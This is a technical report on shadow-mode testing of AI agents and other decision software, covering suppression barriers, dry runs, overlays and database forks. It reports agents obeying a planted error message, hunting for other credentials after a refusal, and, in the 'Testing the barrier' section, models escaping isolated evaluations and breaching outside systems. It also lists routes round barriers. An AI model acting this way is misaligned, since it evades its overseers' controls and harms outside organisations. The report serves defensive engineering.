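# Shadow mode: testing autonomous decision logic on live production events without carrying out its actions

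## What shadow mode is and how it differs from other tests

Shadow mode tests decision-making software in a live operation without letting the software act. The software receives real events and decides what it would do about each one, but a barrier stops its actions from taking effect. Whoever normally does the job keeps doing it, so engineers can compare the software's decisions with the real ones. Europe's programme for modernising air traffic management had made the method part of its testing approach by 2011. Hospitals use it to test diagnostic models on current patients, and software teams use it before changing a rule or model that customers depend on. Recent guidance also recommends it for AI agents, which are language models that can use tools to make payments, send messages or change records. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents for small and medium-sized companies,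 calls it the most important discipline in a 90-day plan for introducing a company's first agent.

In this report, the candidate is the decision logic under test, and the incumbent is the people or system whose decisions take effect during the test. A shadow run is one period of testing. A proposed action is what the candidate would have done, recorded with its parameters (an amount, an account, the text of an email) and the state the candidate saw. A side effect is any change that running the candidate causes outside it, such as a payment, a message, a lock on a database record or extra load on a server. The suppression layer is the part of the system that stops proposed actions from causing side effects.

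The events must be live production events, meaning they come from the systems that serve real customers, patients or aircraft. *The Integrator Advantage* is less strict and lets the agent work through "real or realistic cases" alongside the existing process. According to the paper, shadow mode should reveal problems such as missing data, fragile connections between systems, prompt injection (text in an incoming message that hijacks a model's instructions) and correction work that employees do without anyone noticing. But a person inventing a realistic case can include only the problems they already know about. If clerks have been quietly fixing mistyped order numbers for years, the invented cases will probably have correct order numbers.

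### One event, step by step

For example, an online shop might get 1,000 refund requests a day. Staff decide them, and the shop wants to know whether an AI agent could do the job. The shop's two written rules require senior approval for any refund over $200 and limit each customer to $300 in refunds in 30 days. During the shadow run, the staff are the incumbent and the agent is the candidate.

At 10:02 a.m. a customer writes that her $140 coffee grinder arrived broken and asks for her money back. The shop's software puts the request in the staff queue and sends a copy to the agent. The agent looks up the order, the delivery record and the customer's refund history, which shows $180 in refunds over the past 30 days. It proposes a refund of $140. The suppression layer blocks the payment before it reaches the bank, and the log stores the proposal with the $180 total and the time.

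At 10:40 a clerk opens the same request. She sees that $140 would bring the customer to $320, which is over the cap, so she pays $120. The comparison shows a $20 disagreement. The cap is a written rule, so it is clear that the clerk was right. Many disagreements, such as whether the grinder was really broken, can't be settled by a written rule, and these cause most of the difficulty in judging a shadow run.

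In outline, the loop looks like this:

```
for each live event:
    send event to incumbent and to candidate

    # candidate's side
    state    = candidate reads live state
    proposal = candidate decides (event, state)
    suppression layer stops proposal
    record (event, state, proposal, time)

    # incumbent's side
    action   = incumbent decides and acts
    record (event, action, time)

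    compare (proposal, action)
```

The agent and the clerk work independently, so a careless set-up can record disagreements that are only accidents of timing. Suppose the agent is slow and reads the refund history at 10:41, after the clerk has paid. The history now shows the $300 refund and the request is already settled, so the agent proposes nothing and the log shows a disagreement. Storing the state along with the proposal at least makes the cause visible. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide for AI workflows that act on code repositories, similarly tells teams that want to compare later to save the prediction at the moment of decision rather than reconstruct it from logs.

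The clerk must also not see the agent's proposal. If "$140" appeared on her screen, she might pay it without checking the history, and the agreement in the log would then measure only her trust in the agent. Medical researchers include this condition in the definition of their version of the method. *The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes a test on new patients in real time during which clinicians do not see the model's predictions, so the predictions cannot influence care.

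The candidate may not have processed every event. *Shadow Deployment*, part of the documentation for the decision-rule engine ezrules, describes an evaluator that runs beside production on every incoming event, stores its results separately and returns nothing to the program that sent the event, but it calls this evaluation "best-effort". A shop that logged 1,000 requests and 960 proposals would want to examine the 40 requests without proposals before calculating a rate of agreement. If the agent timed out on long, complicated complaints, those 40 are probably harder than the rest.

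The pseudocode is simplified in that the candidate proposes a single action and stops, whereas an agent usually works in several steps. For example, it might pay a refund, wait for confirmation, then write to the customer. When the suppression layer blocks the payment, the agent still needs a reply before it can continue, and that reply affects what it proposes next.

### Replay, sandboxes, approval and canary release

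Several other tests resemble shadow mode, and people often run them on the same candidate. You can tell the tests apart by whether the candidate works on live events and state, and whether its actions take effect.

| Test | Live events and state? | Do the candidate's actions take effect? | In the refund shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | No, recorded ones | No | The agent decides last month's requests again |
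| Sandbox test | No, invented or copied ones | Only inside the sandbox | The agent pays made-up customers from a test account |
| Shadow mode | Yes | No | The agent decides today's requests and staff pay the refunds |
| Human approval | Yes | Yes, once a person approves each one | The agent prepares a refund and a clerk confirms it |
| Canary release | Yes | Yes, for a small share of cases | The agent really settles 10 of the day's 1,000 requests |

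Replay, which ezrules calls backtesting, is the fastest of these tests. The shop could run a month of requests, some 30,000 of them, through the agent as fast as its computers allow, while a shadow run on the same number would take a month. ezrules treats the two as complementary, with replay used before settling on the direction of a change and shadow mode used once a candidate is ready, to find out whether current traffic holds patterns that the historical window lacked. Replay is also harder to do fairly when the candidate looks things up. To decide a request from 3 March, the agent needs the refund history as it stood on 3 March. If the shop keeps only the current history, the agent will see refunds that had not yet been paid on that date, possibly including the one it is deciding. A candidate in shadow mode reads the current state, so the shop does not have to reconstruct old records.

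A sandbox is a closed test environment with no connection to real systems, so the candidate can safely try actions that would be dangerous anywhere else. Its weakness is that it contains only what its builders chose to include. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tried to measure how much a sandbox misses. They tested new versions of a robot's skills in a sandbox, then in shadow deployment, and activated only those that passed both. Over six rounds of upgrades, the sandbox missed 40% of the regressions (cases where the new version did worse than the old), and shadow deployment caught them. The whole experiment, including the "live" stage, ran in a physics simulator, so the figure is a poor guide to what a shop or a hospital should expect. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a candidate that passes in the sandbox can skip the shadow stage.

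Human approval differs from shadow mode because the agent's proposals take effect once approved, and the person approving them has seen them. *Shadow to Autopilot* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, distinguishes three modes. Shadow predictions never reach users, an "advisory" system shows users its output as a suggestion, and a "co-pilot" carries out low-risk, reversible actions after someone has approved each of them. Moving from shadow mode to approval removes the independent human decision against which the agent's could be measured. When the clerk confirms a suggested refund of $140, the shop doesn't learn what she would have paid without the suggestion. It can, however, learn from what happens after the agent's proposed refunds are paid.

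In a canary release, the candidate acts on a small share of cases without asking for approval before it gets the rest. ezrules has a separate feature for users who want a new rule to affect some live traffic. At 1% of the shop's volume, the agent's decisions, including any mistakes, would affect ten customers a day.

### One method under several names

A search for "shadow mode" alone will miss much of the evidence, because the usual term in medicine is "silent trial". McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, list silent evaluation, shadow trial and shadow evaluation as synonyms. "Shadow mode" also appears in clinical papers, including *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a study in Britain's National Health Service that hid the system's output from radiologists and clinicians. *A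 practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* treats silent evaluation and shadow mode as a single stage. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles published from 2015 to 2025, found 75 that met its criteria, and reported wide variation in the trials' names, descriptions and purposes. The field also lacks clear guidelines for running such trials, according to *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), from Adelaide University, whose researchers led the review.

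Software engineers mostly call shadow mode "shadow deployment". *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) uses that term for running a language model alongside existing workflows while the organisation records its outputs and, at first, does not act on them. Administrators of security rules use a similar method they call report-only mode, in which the system checks a new rule against each real request and logs what the rule would have blocked, but lets the request through.

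"Shadow evaluation" has two different meanings. McCradden and colleagues use it for a silent trial, in which the model's output changes nothing. GitHub's guide uses it for the third of four steps for giving an AI workflow more freedom, after report-only mode and a "staged" mode that previews the changes a workflow would make. In this third step, the workflow makes real changes to a target outside production, such as a temporary repository, so that maintainers can check whether the writing itself works. Of GitHub's four steps, staged mode comes closest to shadow mode as defined here when it runs on live events.

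GitHub's extra step is useful because a log of proposed actions can show whether the workflow's judgement is sound, but not whether its permissions are right or whether two copies running at once would both make the same change. In the shop, the equivalent would be to let the agent post refunds to a duplicate ledger that pays nobody. If a request reached the agent twice, the duplicate ledger would show two refunds instead of one. When a source uses the word "shadow", it is therefore worth checking where the writes went.

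### Air traffic control

Air traffic control adopted shadow mode early because new control systems must be tested on real traffic without putting aircraft at risk. SESAR, the European Union's programme for modernising air traffic management, made shadow mode part of its standard approach. In *SESAR Validation activities*, a presentation in Madrid, Cristiano Baldoni (2011), who managed the Italian air navigation service ENAV's contribution to SESAR, described "operational shadow mode" and live trials as ways to test a system in conditions as close as possible to those in which it would eventually work. *Single Remote Tower Validation Strategy*, the plan for testing a remote control tower, uses the term "shadow passive mode" for tests in which the new system does not interfere and plays no active part in managing traffic.

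Shadow mode is well suited to airspace planning. Air traffic controllers divide the sky among themselves in blocks called sectors. A tool could propose a division based on the day's real traffic while the supervisor on duty still chose the one controllers used. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SolPJ.09 W2 44 V3 Contextual Note* describes work on balancing traffic demand against capacity that used shadow mode alongside real-time simulations and feasibility assessments.

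CORDIS's *Flight Information Exchange*, a call for a large demonstration project on the EU's research portal, gives the clearest official definition. Shadow mode had to show that control centres with the new equipment could process all live traffic information, including radar data, flight plans and weather, with enough performance and stability and "without direct impact on air traffic". The call suggests running the test on an operational system switched to a test mode. Live trials do affect traffic, so the project had to complete all the related safety and security work before attempting them. The call therefore put shadow mode first, followed by preparation for live trials and then the trials themselves. Its criterion for shadow mode is whether the system can keep up with real traffic, which is a more modest requirement than making good decisions.

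The next project, PJ27, planned to involve the German, French and Italian air navigation services and EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. Controllers would handle current traffic on the new equipment, coordinate flights and hand them over between centres, and practise falling back when the equipment failed. According to CORDIS, the only difference from real operations was that clearances (the controllers' instructions and permissions to pilots) would not go to the real aircraft. The candidate in PJ27 was therefore people and equipment together, whereas in the refund shop it is an agent working alone. The barrier was also simpler to specify because it had to block only one kind of message. An agent that can reach a payment system, an email account and a customer database can cause side effects in many more ways.

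## Stopping actions before they take effect

The shop can't rely on a prompt instruction such as "This is a test. Do not issue refunds" to stop its agent from paying anyone, even though this is the easiest method and the agent may well obey. The shop is running the test because it doesn't yet know how the agent behaves on live requests, and an instruction that works only if the agent obeys will fail in the cases the test is meant to find. An engineer who built an autonomous trading system writes in an article for O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that "prompts are not permissions." He recommends treating an agent's output like a form from an untrusted user. Ordinary code with fixed rules checks each proposal, and only that code can carry it out.

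*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for software that checks agents' actions before they run, gives examples of well-intentioned agents acting harmfully. In one, an agent with write access to a database reads a planted error message that recommends deleting a damaged table, and it deletes the table to be helpful. In another, an agent is refused permission and searches for different credentials instead of reporting the problem. In a shadow run, every payment the agent attempts can be refused in this way, unless the system hides the refusal by returning an invented reply. The mechanism that blocks actions therefore has to hold even when the agent looks for a way around it.

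### Where the barrier can sit

Engineers can put the suppression layer in several places between the agent's decision and the customer's bank account.

| Place | What stops the refund | How a refund could still get out |
|---|---|---|
| Flag in the agent's code | A check for "shadow mode" before each payment | Someone adds a payment function without the check |
| Wrapper round the tools | Extra code that runs whenever the agent calls a tool | The agent writes a script that contacts the payment provider directly |
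| Gateway | A separate server between the agent and its tools | The agent's machine has another route to the provider |
| Read-only credentials | The provider, which rejects payments made with the agent's key | The agent finds a second key in a configuration file |
| Network blocking | A firewall that allows only listed addresses | The provider uses one address for both lookups and refunds |

The flag is the weakest safeguard because it is part of the software under test. It can fail even when the model behaves normally. If the shop runs the agent on ten servers and one starts with an old configuration, about a tenth of the proposed refunds will actually be paid.

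A wrapper can capture the most information about what the agent is doing. Errico notes that it can record the user's original request, the conversation and any reasoning the agent's software exposes, which makes it a good place to log proposed actions. He rates its resistance to bypass as only medium, because it misses calls made through unwrapped code or tools added later. He rates a gateway higher, provided the network forces all tool traffic through it. A gateway also requires little change to the agent, just a new address for its tools. But it misses raw database connections, local files, shell commands and web requests that don't use the expected protocol.

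Errico rates monitoring in the operating system's kernel, the core that every program must go through to open a file or a connection, highest for bypass resistance. But at that level, as at a firewall, a customer lookup and an email both appear as outgoing data, usually encrypted. The barriers that are hardest to bypass therefore tend to have the least information about the actions they stop, and Errico recommends using several together. He bases his ratings on his judgement as a designer and reports no measurements, but his reasoning fits the refund shop. A wrapper could record the $140 proposal, a gateway could stop it, and read-only keys and a firewall could block requests that took another path to the provider.

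The O'Reilly article goes further and says that, ideally, an agent should not hold even read-only keys. A separate program fetches the data with its own keys and gives the agent a fixed snapshot. In a shadow run, the log can also store that snapshot as a record of the exact data the agent used for each proposal.

Some companies rent an agent that runs entirely on its vendor's servers, where they control neither the code nor the network. They depend on the vendor to provide a hook that calls their checking program before each action and waits for the answer. Errico rejects hooks that let the action proceed while the check is running. If the vendor offers no suitable hook, the company can put barriers in front of the tools and databases it owns, but these don't cover the vendor's own tools.

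Every barrier also needs a rule for what happens when it breaks. Errico's specification forbids a system to "fail open", which means letting actions through when the check is unavailable. Failing closed, which means blocking them, can disrupt normal operation because a broken check stops the work. It does little harm in a shadow run because staff are still deciding all the refunds. An hour's outage leaves a gap in the log but doesn't make any customer wait longer.

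### Telling reads from writes

A suppression layer has to stop writes but let reads through, because the agent needs to look up orders and refund histories. The labels on calls don't reliably show whether a call is a read or a write.

On the web, a GET request normally fetches something, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests normally change something. But in Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs across many machines, a client sends a POST request to check whether it has a certain permission. A gateway that blocked every POST would block this harmless check. Letting through a GET request that changes something is a worse error. Many email newsletters contain an unsubscribe link, and on some sites just opening the link, which sends a GET request, removes the reader from the list.

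An operation's name can also be misleading. Suppose the shop's agent has a tool called `get_return_label`, which sounds like a lookup but buys postage from a courier and returns the printed label. Calling it a hundred times would buy postage for a hundred parcels. Someone therefore has to find out what each operation does and list the safe ones. Some entries need conditions, because a tool such as a general database tool might be safe only for one kind of query on one table.

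The gateway can then follow a simple rule:

```
if operation is on the reviewed list of reads
   and its parameters meet the listed conditions:
       forward it with a read-only key
else:
       do not forward it
       record it as a proposed action
       return a stub response
```

The gateway treats unknown calls as writes because forwarding a write by mistake does much more harm than blocking a lookup. If the gateway blocks a harmless lookup, the agent lacks some information and may make a poor proposal, but an engineer can see the blocked call in the log and add it to the list that afternoon. If the gateway forwards an unknown write, the money has already gone. When a supplier adds a new operation to one of the tools, the gateway blocks it until someone has reviewed it, whereas a list of forbidden writes would let it through.

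### How Kubernetes handles dry runs

Kubernetes has a feature called a dry run, which lets a user see what a change would do without making it. For example, a user might ask Kubernetes to start a new program on a cluster of machines. Normally the cluster's central server checks the request, fills in missing settings and stores the result, and other parts of Kubernetes then start the program. If the user adds `dryRun=All` to the request, the server does everything except store the result. According to the official Kubernetes documentation, the user gets back the object that the server would have stored, with the normal status code, or an error if the real request would have failed.

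Skipping the storage stage would not prevent side effects caused by extensions. Companies can attach their own programs, called admission webhooks, which the server calls for each request. One webhook might reject programs without an owner's name. Another might add an entry to a billing register every time someone starts a program, and the server can't control that entry.

So each webhook has to declare its side effects in advance. Kubernetes' documentation page on these extensions, *Dynamic Admission Control*, lists two acceptable declarations.

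| Declaration | Meaning | What happens to a dry run |
|---|---|---|
| `None` | The webhook has no side effects | The server consults the webhook |
| `NoneOnDryRun` | The webhook may have side effects but skips them when a request is marked as a dry run | The server consults the webhook |
| Neither of these | The webhook has side effects, or nobody has said | The server refuses the dry run |

Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, the design document for the feature, specifies that in the third case the server should reject the whole request with an error. If the server skipped the webhook and continued, a dry run might succeed and the real request then fail because that webhook rejected it. Older webhooks could declare their side effects as "Some" or "Unknown", according to a description of the setting in code published by Materialize, a database company. Kubernetes treats both the same way, so it applies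 the rule that unknown calls count as writes.

Refusing a dry run can disrupt other software. Koski's bug report, *Juju 2.8 creates admission webhook without dry run support*, describes a cluster where Istio, a program that manages traffic between services, could not finish starting up. Istio was checking the cluster as it started, and a webhook from the deployment tool Juju did not support dry runs. The failure was annoying but visible, and Juju's developers found out about it and fixed the webhook.

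Kubernetes' guarantee that a dry run has no side effects depends on developers declaring their webhooks' side effects truthfully, and a shadow run that copied the scheme would have the same weakness. If a developer wrongly declares `None` for the billing webhook, a dry run will produce bills for programs that never ran, because the server cannot monitor what a webhook does elsewhere.

The other weakness is that Kubernetes requires the same authorisation for a dry run as for the real change, so an agent that makes its own dry runs must hold credentials that can also make real changes. Only the `dryRun` setting in each request then prevents a real change. According to the documentation, a request containing `dryRun` with no value allows side effects, so an agent that left out `=All` would change the live cluster. It is safer for a gateway to hold the credentials and add `dryRun=All` to every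 request itself.

A successful dry run also returns a random identifier, a creation time and sometimes a network address. The server generates these values for each request, so they will probably differ when someone makes the request for real. If the shop's payment provider offered dry runs, an agent that copied the refund number from one into an email would be citing a refund that doesn't exist.

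### What a staged preview leaves untested

A dry run stops just before the write, so it can't reveal faults in the write itself. GitHub's guide addresses this by starting with report-only mode, then moving to a staged preview, trial writes to a disposable target, and finally direct writes to production.

GitHub considers staged mode sufficient when the main risk is a bad decision. A preview doesn't test permissions, duplicate changes, or anything a write triggers, such as a second workflow that starts when a file changes. When these matter, maintainers need to check the state of the repository after the writes, since it could be wrong even if every proposal was correct.

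The guide recommends using three repositories. The production repository supplies live events and remains the source of truth. An operations repository holds the workflow's predictions and people's later corrections. The third repository receives the trial writes and should stay small enough to throw away. GitHub warns against letting it grow into a second system that people rely on. GitHub also advises teams to record who made each correction and whether it came from a person or a program, because a later edit by another automated process is poor evidence that the workflow was wrong.

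The disposable target also has limitations. The shop's payment provider might offer a test account that accepts any refund, while the live account rejects refunds larger than the original payment. The agent's permissions on the test account may also be broader than those it will have on the live account. Because the suppression layer redirects writes at this step instead of blocking them, a wrong address in a configuration file could send a trial refund to a real customer. Giving the agent a key that works only on the test account prevents this, because the live account would reject the refund.

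### Effects that survive suppression

Even a barrier that stops every write leaves the candidate reading, calculating and storing data, and these activities have side effects too.

Reading an item can change its state. Opening an email, for example, can mark it as read. If the agent opens a complaint first, a clerk scanning the inbox for unread messages may never see it, and the customer won't get a refund. Many queues hand each item to one reader and then remove it, so the agent could take an item before the live system handles it. The agent should therefore receive its own copy of each event and look things up in a copy of the mailbox or database. Where no copy exists, engineers need a way to read items without changing them, and they should test that it leaves them unchanged.

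**Load and rate limits.** If the agent makes three lookups for each of 1,000 daily requests, the shop's systems must answer 3,000 extra queries a day, many of them when the clerks are also busiest. Outside services often limit how many calls a customer can make per minute, so an agent that shares the clerks' key could use up the allowance and leave them unable to pay anyone. A lookup may also briefly lock a database record and delay a clerk's update. Kubernetes' design document lists quota and rate-limit enforcement among the server components that might have side effects and need checking for dry runs. A request that changes nothing may still count towards a limit. Separate keys with their own limits help, as do copies of the database and a rule that drops the agent's calls first when a system is busy. Dropped calls should be logged, since they will be concentrated in the busiest hours.

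The company pays for the agent's model requests whether or not its actions are carried out. The O'Reilly article describes an agent that loses its connection, loops on out-of-date information and uses up its quota of model requests in minutes. If the live business shares that quota, an agent in shadow mode can take down a working service. A limit on the number of steps per event would end the loop, and a separate account with a daily budget would cap spending and protect the live service.

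A call that the gateway classes as a read can still send private data to an outside company. For example, if the agent searches the web for a customer's name and address to check whether a delivery complaint is plausible, the search company receives those details. Errico says log files, error messages and the extra data attached to outside calls can also leak information during permitted operations, and that checks on individual actions only partly solve this problem. For a shadow run, the safest course is to treat any call that carries free text to an outside company as a write. The gateway can allow a short list of exceptions, such as the model's own provider, and remove names and account numbers before forwarding the text.

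**Personal data.** The shadow log will gradually become a second copy of the shop's customer records, including complaints and refund histories. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, reading and storing personal data already count as processing, so the law can apply even if the agent takes no action. The shop should establish its legal basis for processing the data before the first event arrives, give the agent only the fields it needs, restrict who can open the log and set a date for deleting it. Some of these limits make the test less useful. For example, if the shop deletes the stored state after a week, it can't investigate a disagreement that a customer raises a month later.

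### Testing the barrier

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that models had reached real organisations' systems during evaluations that were supposed to be isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six runs, grouped into three incidents, versions of its Claude model gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The tests ran in an outside partner's environment. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither company noticed the open connection until July. Anthropic wrote that validating every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

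On 31 August Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) again attributed the access to a misconfiguration in the partner's environment. It also mentioned an August report by the UK AI Security Institute on unauthorised actions by one of the same models. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access in that test, so isolation had not failed. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic also attributed its own incidents to "a failure of operational security" and two problems in the models' behaviour, one of them a willingness to take harmful actions for the sake of a narrow task. Reuters reported that Anthropic had paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models for several weeks and resumed them with new safeguards.

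In the OpenAI case, disclosed earlier in July, the models broke through an existing barrier, whereas Anthropic's had gone through an opening that nobody knew was there. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's models used a previously unknown vulnerability to leave an isolated test environment and then breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) describes further incidents at Meta and Moonshot AI, and an open letter in which 499 signatories ask developers to disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet by default.

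These tests measured hacking ability, and a refund agent's job is much tamer. But a shadow run relies on the same kind of assumption, and it can't follow the letter's advice completely, because a candidate without any connection would receive no live events. Testing the model in advance can't replace a reliable barrier either. In a later assessment, Anthropic said its pre-release audits had not revealed that misbehaviour this severe was present.

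The shop can test its barrier by trying to get something through it. In a simple version from Errico's specification, the tester sets a rule that forbids an action, submits that action, and verifies that nothing executes and that the system records the refusal. Before the first live request, an engineer could try to send a one-cent refund to an account the shop owns and an email to a mailbox it controls, each with a unique reference. She should try every route the agent might use, including its normal tools, a script on its machine and each key stored there. Then she should check the bank account and the mailbox, because the suppression layer's log would not record a write that bypassed the layer.

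She also needs to send the same refund once from outside the barrier and confirm that it arrives. Otherwise, if a mistyped account number made the refund fail, she could wrongly conclude that the barrier had blocked it. Testing again with the suppression layer switched off would show whether the agent's calls fail, as they should, or reach the provider.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a paper from a company that builds such barriers, reports a larger test of this kind. The barrier issues a signed permit for each approved action, and the tools reject any call without one. All 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly failed, as did 10,000 attempts through a different software route. Coverage, the share of execution attempts in which no action ran without a valid permit, was 0.9993 in normal use and 0.9987 when the test included deliberate bypass attempts. Fatmi attributes the shortfall in normal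 use to faults and malformed requests that the test introduced on purpose. The figures are hard to reconcile, because bypass attempts that all failed should not have lowered the coverage. If the refund shop had a coverage of 0.9993 and its agent proposed 1,000 refunds a day, about 21 real refunds would go out in a 30-day run.

Trial writes reveal missing barriers and forgotten routes, such as the open connection in Anthropic's case. They are much less likely to reveal an unknown vulnerability like the kind OpenAI's models used, because the engineer can only try routes she has thought of. A candidate that can find such flaws also needs live monitoring and fewer connections. For an ordinary refund agent, the more common danger is that somebody adds a tool or replaces a key during the run. The shop can schedule its one-cent refunds every day and after each change, and stop the agent automatically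 if one reaches the bank.

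## What the system is told after a stopped action

After the gateway blocks a refund, the agent is still working on the case, so the shop has to decide what to tell it.

Suppose a customer reports at 11:15 that her $60 kettle arrived with a cracked lid. She has received $200 in refunds over the past 30 days, so another $60 would bring her total to $260, within the $300 cap. In normal operation, the agent would check the order, pay the refund, check the refund history to confirm the new total, and email the customer.

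In the shadow run, the gateway stops the payment but replies that the payment succeeded. When the agent opens the refund history, the total is still $200. This is a read-after-write problem, in which a program reads data it has just changed and doesn't find the change. The agent might pay again, so that the log shows two refunds of $60. It might decide that the payment system is broken and pass the case to a person, or it might work out that it is in a test and behave differently. In each case, the rest of the log records the agent's response to a fault that the shop created.

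A double refund in the log could still point to a real weakness, because live payment systems are sometimes slow to update their records. But this agent encounters that delay in every case, and a live agent would encounter it only occasionally, so the shop couldn't use the number of double refunds in the log to estimate how many the agent would pay in live use.

The possible replies differ mainly in what the agent finds when it checks the history.

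| Reply | What the agent gets after trying to pay $60 | Total it then reads | What happens to the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing, because the run ends | None | The agent never writes it |
| Stub response | A fixed message such as "succeeded" | $200 | The agent writes it with contradictory information |
| Overlay | "Succeeded", and the gateway keeps the refund in a private layer over the live data | $260 | The agent confirms the refund, and the gateway holds the email |
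| Forked database | The result of making the change in a private copy | $260 | The same as with an overlay |
| Simulated reply | Another model's prediction of the real reply | $260, if the simulator keeps track | The agent writes it on the basis of the predictions |

### Ending the run or sending a fixed reply

Ending the run at the first write is the easiest choice, and it means everything in the log is based on real data. The shop learns whether the agent would have paid and how much, which may be most of what it wants to know. For a candidate that makes one decision per event, such as a rule that flags suspicious orders, nothing is lost. But the shop will never see the agent's emails, so it won't find out that the agent promises the money by tomorrow when the bank takes five days. The first write may also be trivial. If the agent starts each case by tagging the request "in review", every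 run will end before the agent has decided anything.

A stub response lets the agent continue, and it works well when no later step depends on what the action changed. For example, a mail server usually confirms only that it has accepted a message, so a stub that does the same matches what the agent would see in real use.

Refunds are harder. The stub could report the payment as "pending", which would explain the unchanged total. But if the real provider settles refunds immediately, the agent will write emails about a delay that doesn't exist. A stub that always reports success also hides failures. If the real provider rejects 2% of refunds, for example because of closed accounts, a live agent handling 1,000 refunds a day would face about 20 rejections, while the shadow run would include none.

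The gateway could instead tell the agent that it blocked the payment. This avoids the false confirmation but changes what the agent does next. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, tested a barrier of this kind on simulated missions, including medical evacuations. The barrier applied each proposed call to a shadow copy of the simulated world, checked the result against the rules and undid it, then carried out the call only if the rules allowed it. A planner that didn't know the rules reached a forbidden state in most missions without the barrier and in none with it. In four out of five episodes with a refusal, the planner still reached an acceptable outcome. That is a good result for a safety barrier but a problem in a shadow run, because the shop wants to know what the agent does after paying,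 and the steps after a refusal show how it recovers from refusals instead.

### Reading back its own changes

An overlay solves the read-after-write problem by showing the agent its own changes. The idea is familiar from file storage. The Linux kernel documentation describes an overlay filesystem as a combination of an upper and a lower filesystem. When both contain a file of the same name, a program sees the upper one. For the shop, the live records form the lower layer and the agent's changes form the upper one:

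```
on a write:
    save the change in the agent's private layer
    return the reply that a real success would give

on a read:
    fetch the live record
    apply the agent's saved changes to it
    return the result
```

For the kettle, the gateway fetches the live total of $200, adds the saved $60 and returns $260. The agent has no reason to pay again and goes on to write its email.

In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a working system along these lines. It applies an agent's file changes to a private view, and the agent then reads from that view. It holds messages and other outside actions in an outbox, with a record of their content and destination. When the task ends, the system checks everything together and either carries it out or discards it. A shadow run would always discard it. In a test of five failed agent runs, Cordon undid the changes in a median of about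 4 milliseconds and passed all 15 checks that work could resume afterwards.

Chen and colleagues promise this clean reversal only for local changes made through their system, which blocks or logs changes made any other way. In the shop, engineers would have to identify every record a refund affects. If they remember the refund total but forget the order's status, the agent will see a refunded order still marked "awaiting decision". The agent must also be able to look up the invented refund number.

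The larger difficulty is that clerks change the live data under the overlay all day during a shadow run. Locke warns in a revision of the kernel documentation that changing the lower filesystem while the overlay is in use makes the overlay's behaviour "undefined", though it won't cause a crash.

Suppose a clerk pays the same customer $60 for the kettle before the agent checks the history. The live total is now $260, but the overlay adds the agent's $60 and returns $320, so the agent calculates that it has exceeded the cap. The engineers could instead store the total of $260 in the overlay and have the agent read that in place of the live total. That gives the right answer until another clerk pays the customer $30 for a different order. The total should then be $290, but the agent still reads $260.

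A better method is to label each payment with its request number. The gateway can then leave out the clerk's payment for the kettle, keep the $30 for the other order and add the agent's $60, which gives $290. This works only if the live records show which request each payment belongs to.

### Forking the database

With an overlay, engineers have to write code that predicts the effects of each change, whereas with a fork, the database does that work. *BranchBench* (2026), a paper on testing databases for use by agents, defines a branch as an isolated state that comes from a parent and can change independently, while sharing as much unchanged data as possible. For each request, the database needs to copy only the shop's records that the agent changes.

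When the agent records its $60 refund in the fork, the database calculates the new total and applies its usual checks. If the refund breaks a rule against refunding more than the original price, the agent gets the real error message. *Zeta-Lite* (2026), a paper on a database that runs in a web browser, describes branches that cover the tables' structure as well as their contents. Dropping a branch restores the earlier state without further cleanup.

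Speed could be a problem. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that many database systems took seconds or minutes to create a branch. In an experiment that called for 1,000 steps of trying alternatives, the database service Neon completed 3% of them because it limits the number of branches open at once. DoltgreSQL completed 17% before the two-hour limit. The refund shop would put much less load on the database. If its 1,000 requests arrive over ten hours and each takes the agent two minutes, it will have three or four forks open on average. A one-minute wait for each fork matters more, because the clerk may settle the request in the meantime.

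*BranchBench* also assumes that nobody else is using the database, so its results are weak evidence about a shop with clerks at work. A fork made at 11:15 won't contain the $30 that a clerk pays at 11:20. This is usually harmless for a case that lasts two minutes, and it has the advantage that the agent's data doesn't change halfway through.

The shop can fork only its own systems, so calls to the payment provider or the courier still need a stub or a simulated reply. Engineers also have to disconnect the fork from any program that acts on the database's contents. A background job that pays new refund records, for example, will send the customer a real $60 if someone connects it to the fork.

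### Starting afresh or letting the imagined state run on

With an overlay or a fork, the shop can discard the agent's simulated changes before each new request, so that the agent starts again from the real records, or keep them for the whole run.

Suppose the clerk looks at the photo of the kettle and refuses the refund that the agent would have paid. At 3 p.m. the same customer asks for $70 for a faulty toaster. If the shop has discarded the agent's changes, the agent sees the real total of $200 and proposes paying the $70, which would bring her total to $270, under the cap. If the agent had been in charge, it would already have paid her $60 that morning, and the $70 would have taken her total to $330, over the cap. Discarding the changes hides the consequences of the agent's earlier decisions, including slow ones such as using up the month's refund budget.

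If the shop keeps the changes, the agent sees $260 and can work out that only $40 is left. However, the customer is responding to what the clerk decided. Her message may say "You refused to refund my kettle this morning" when the agent's records, which reflect its own decision, show that she got her money. The agent might tell her so.

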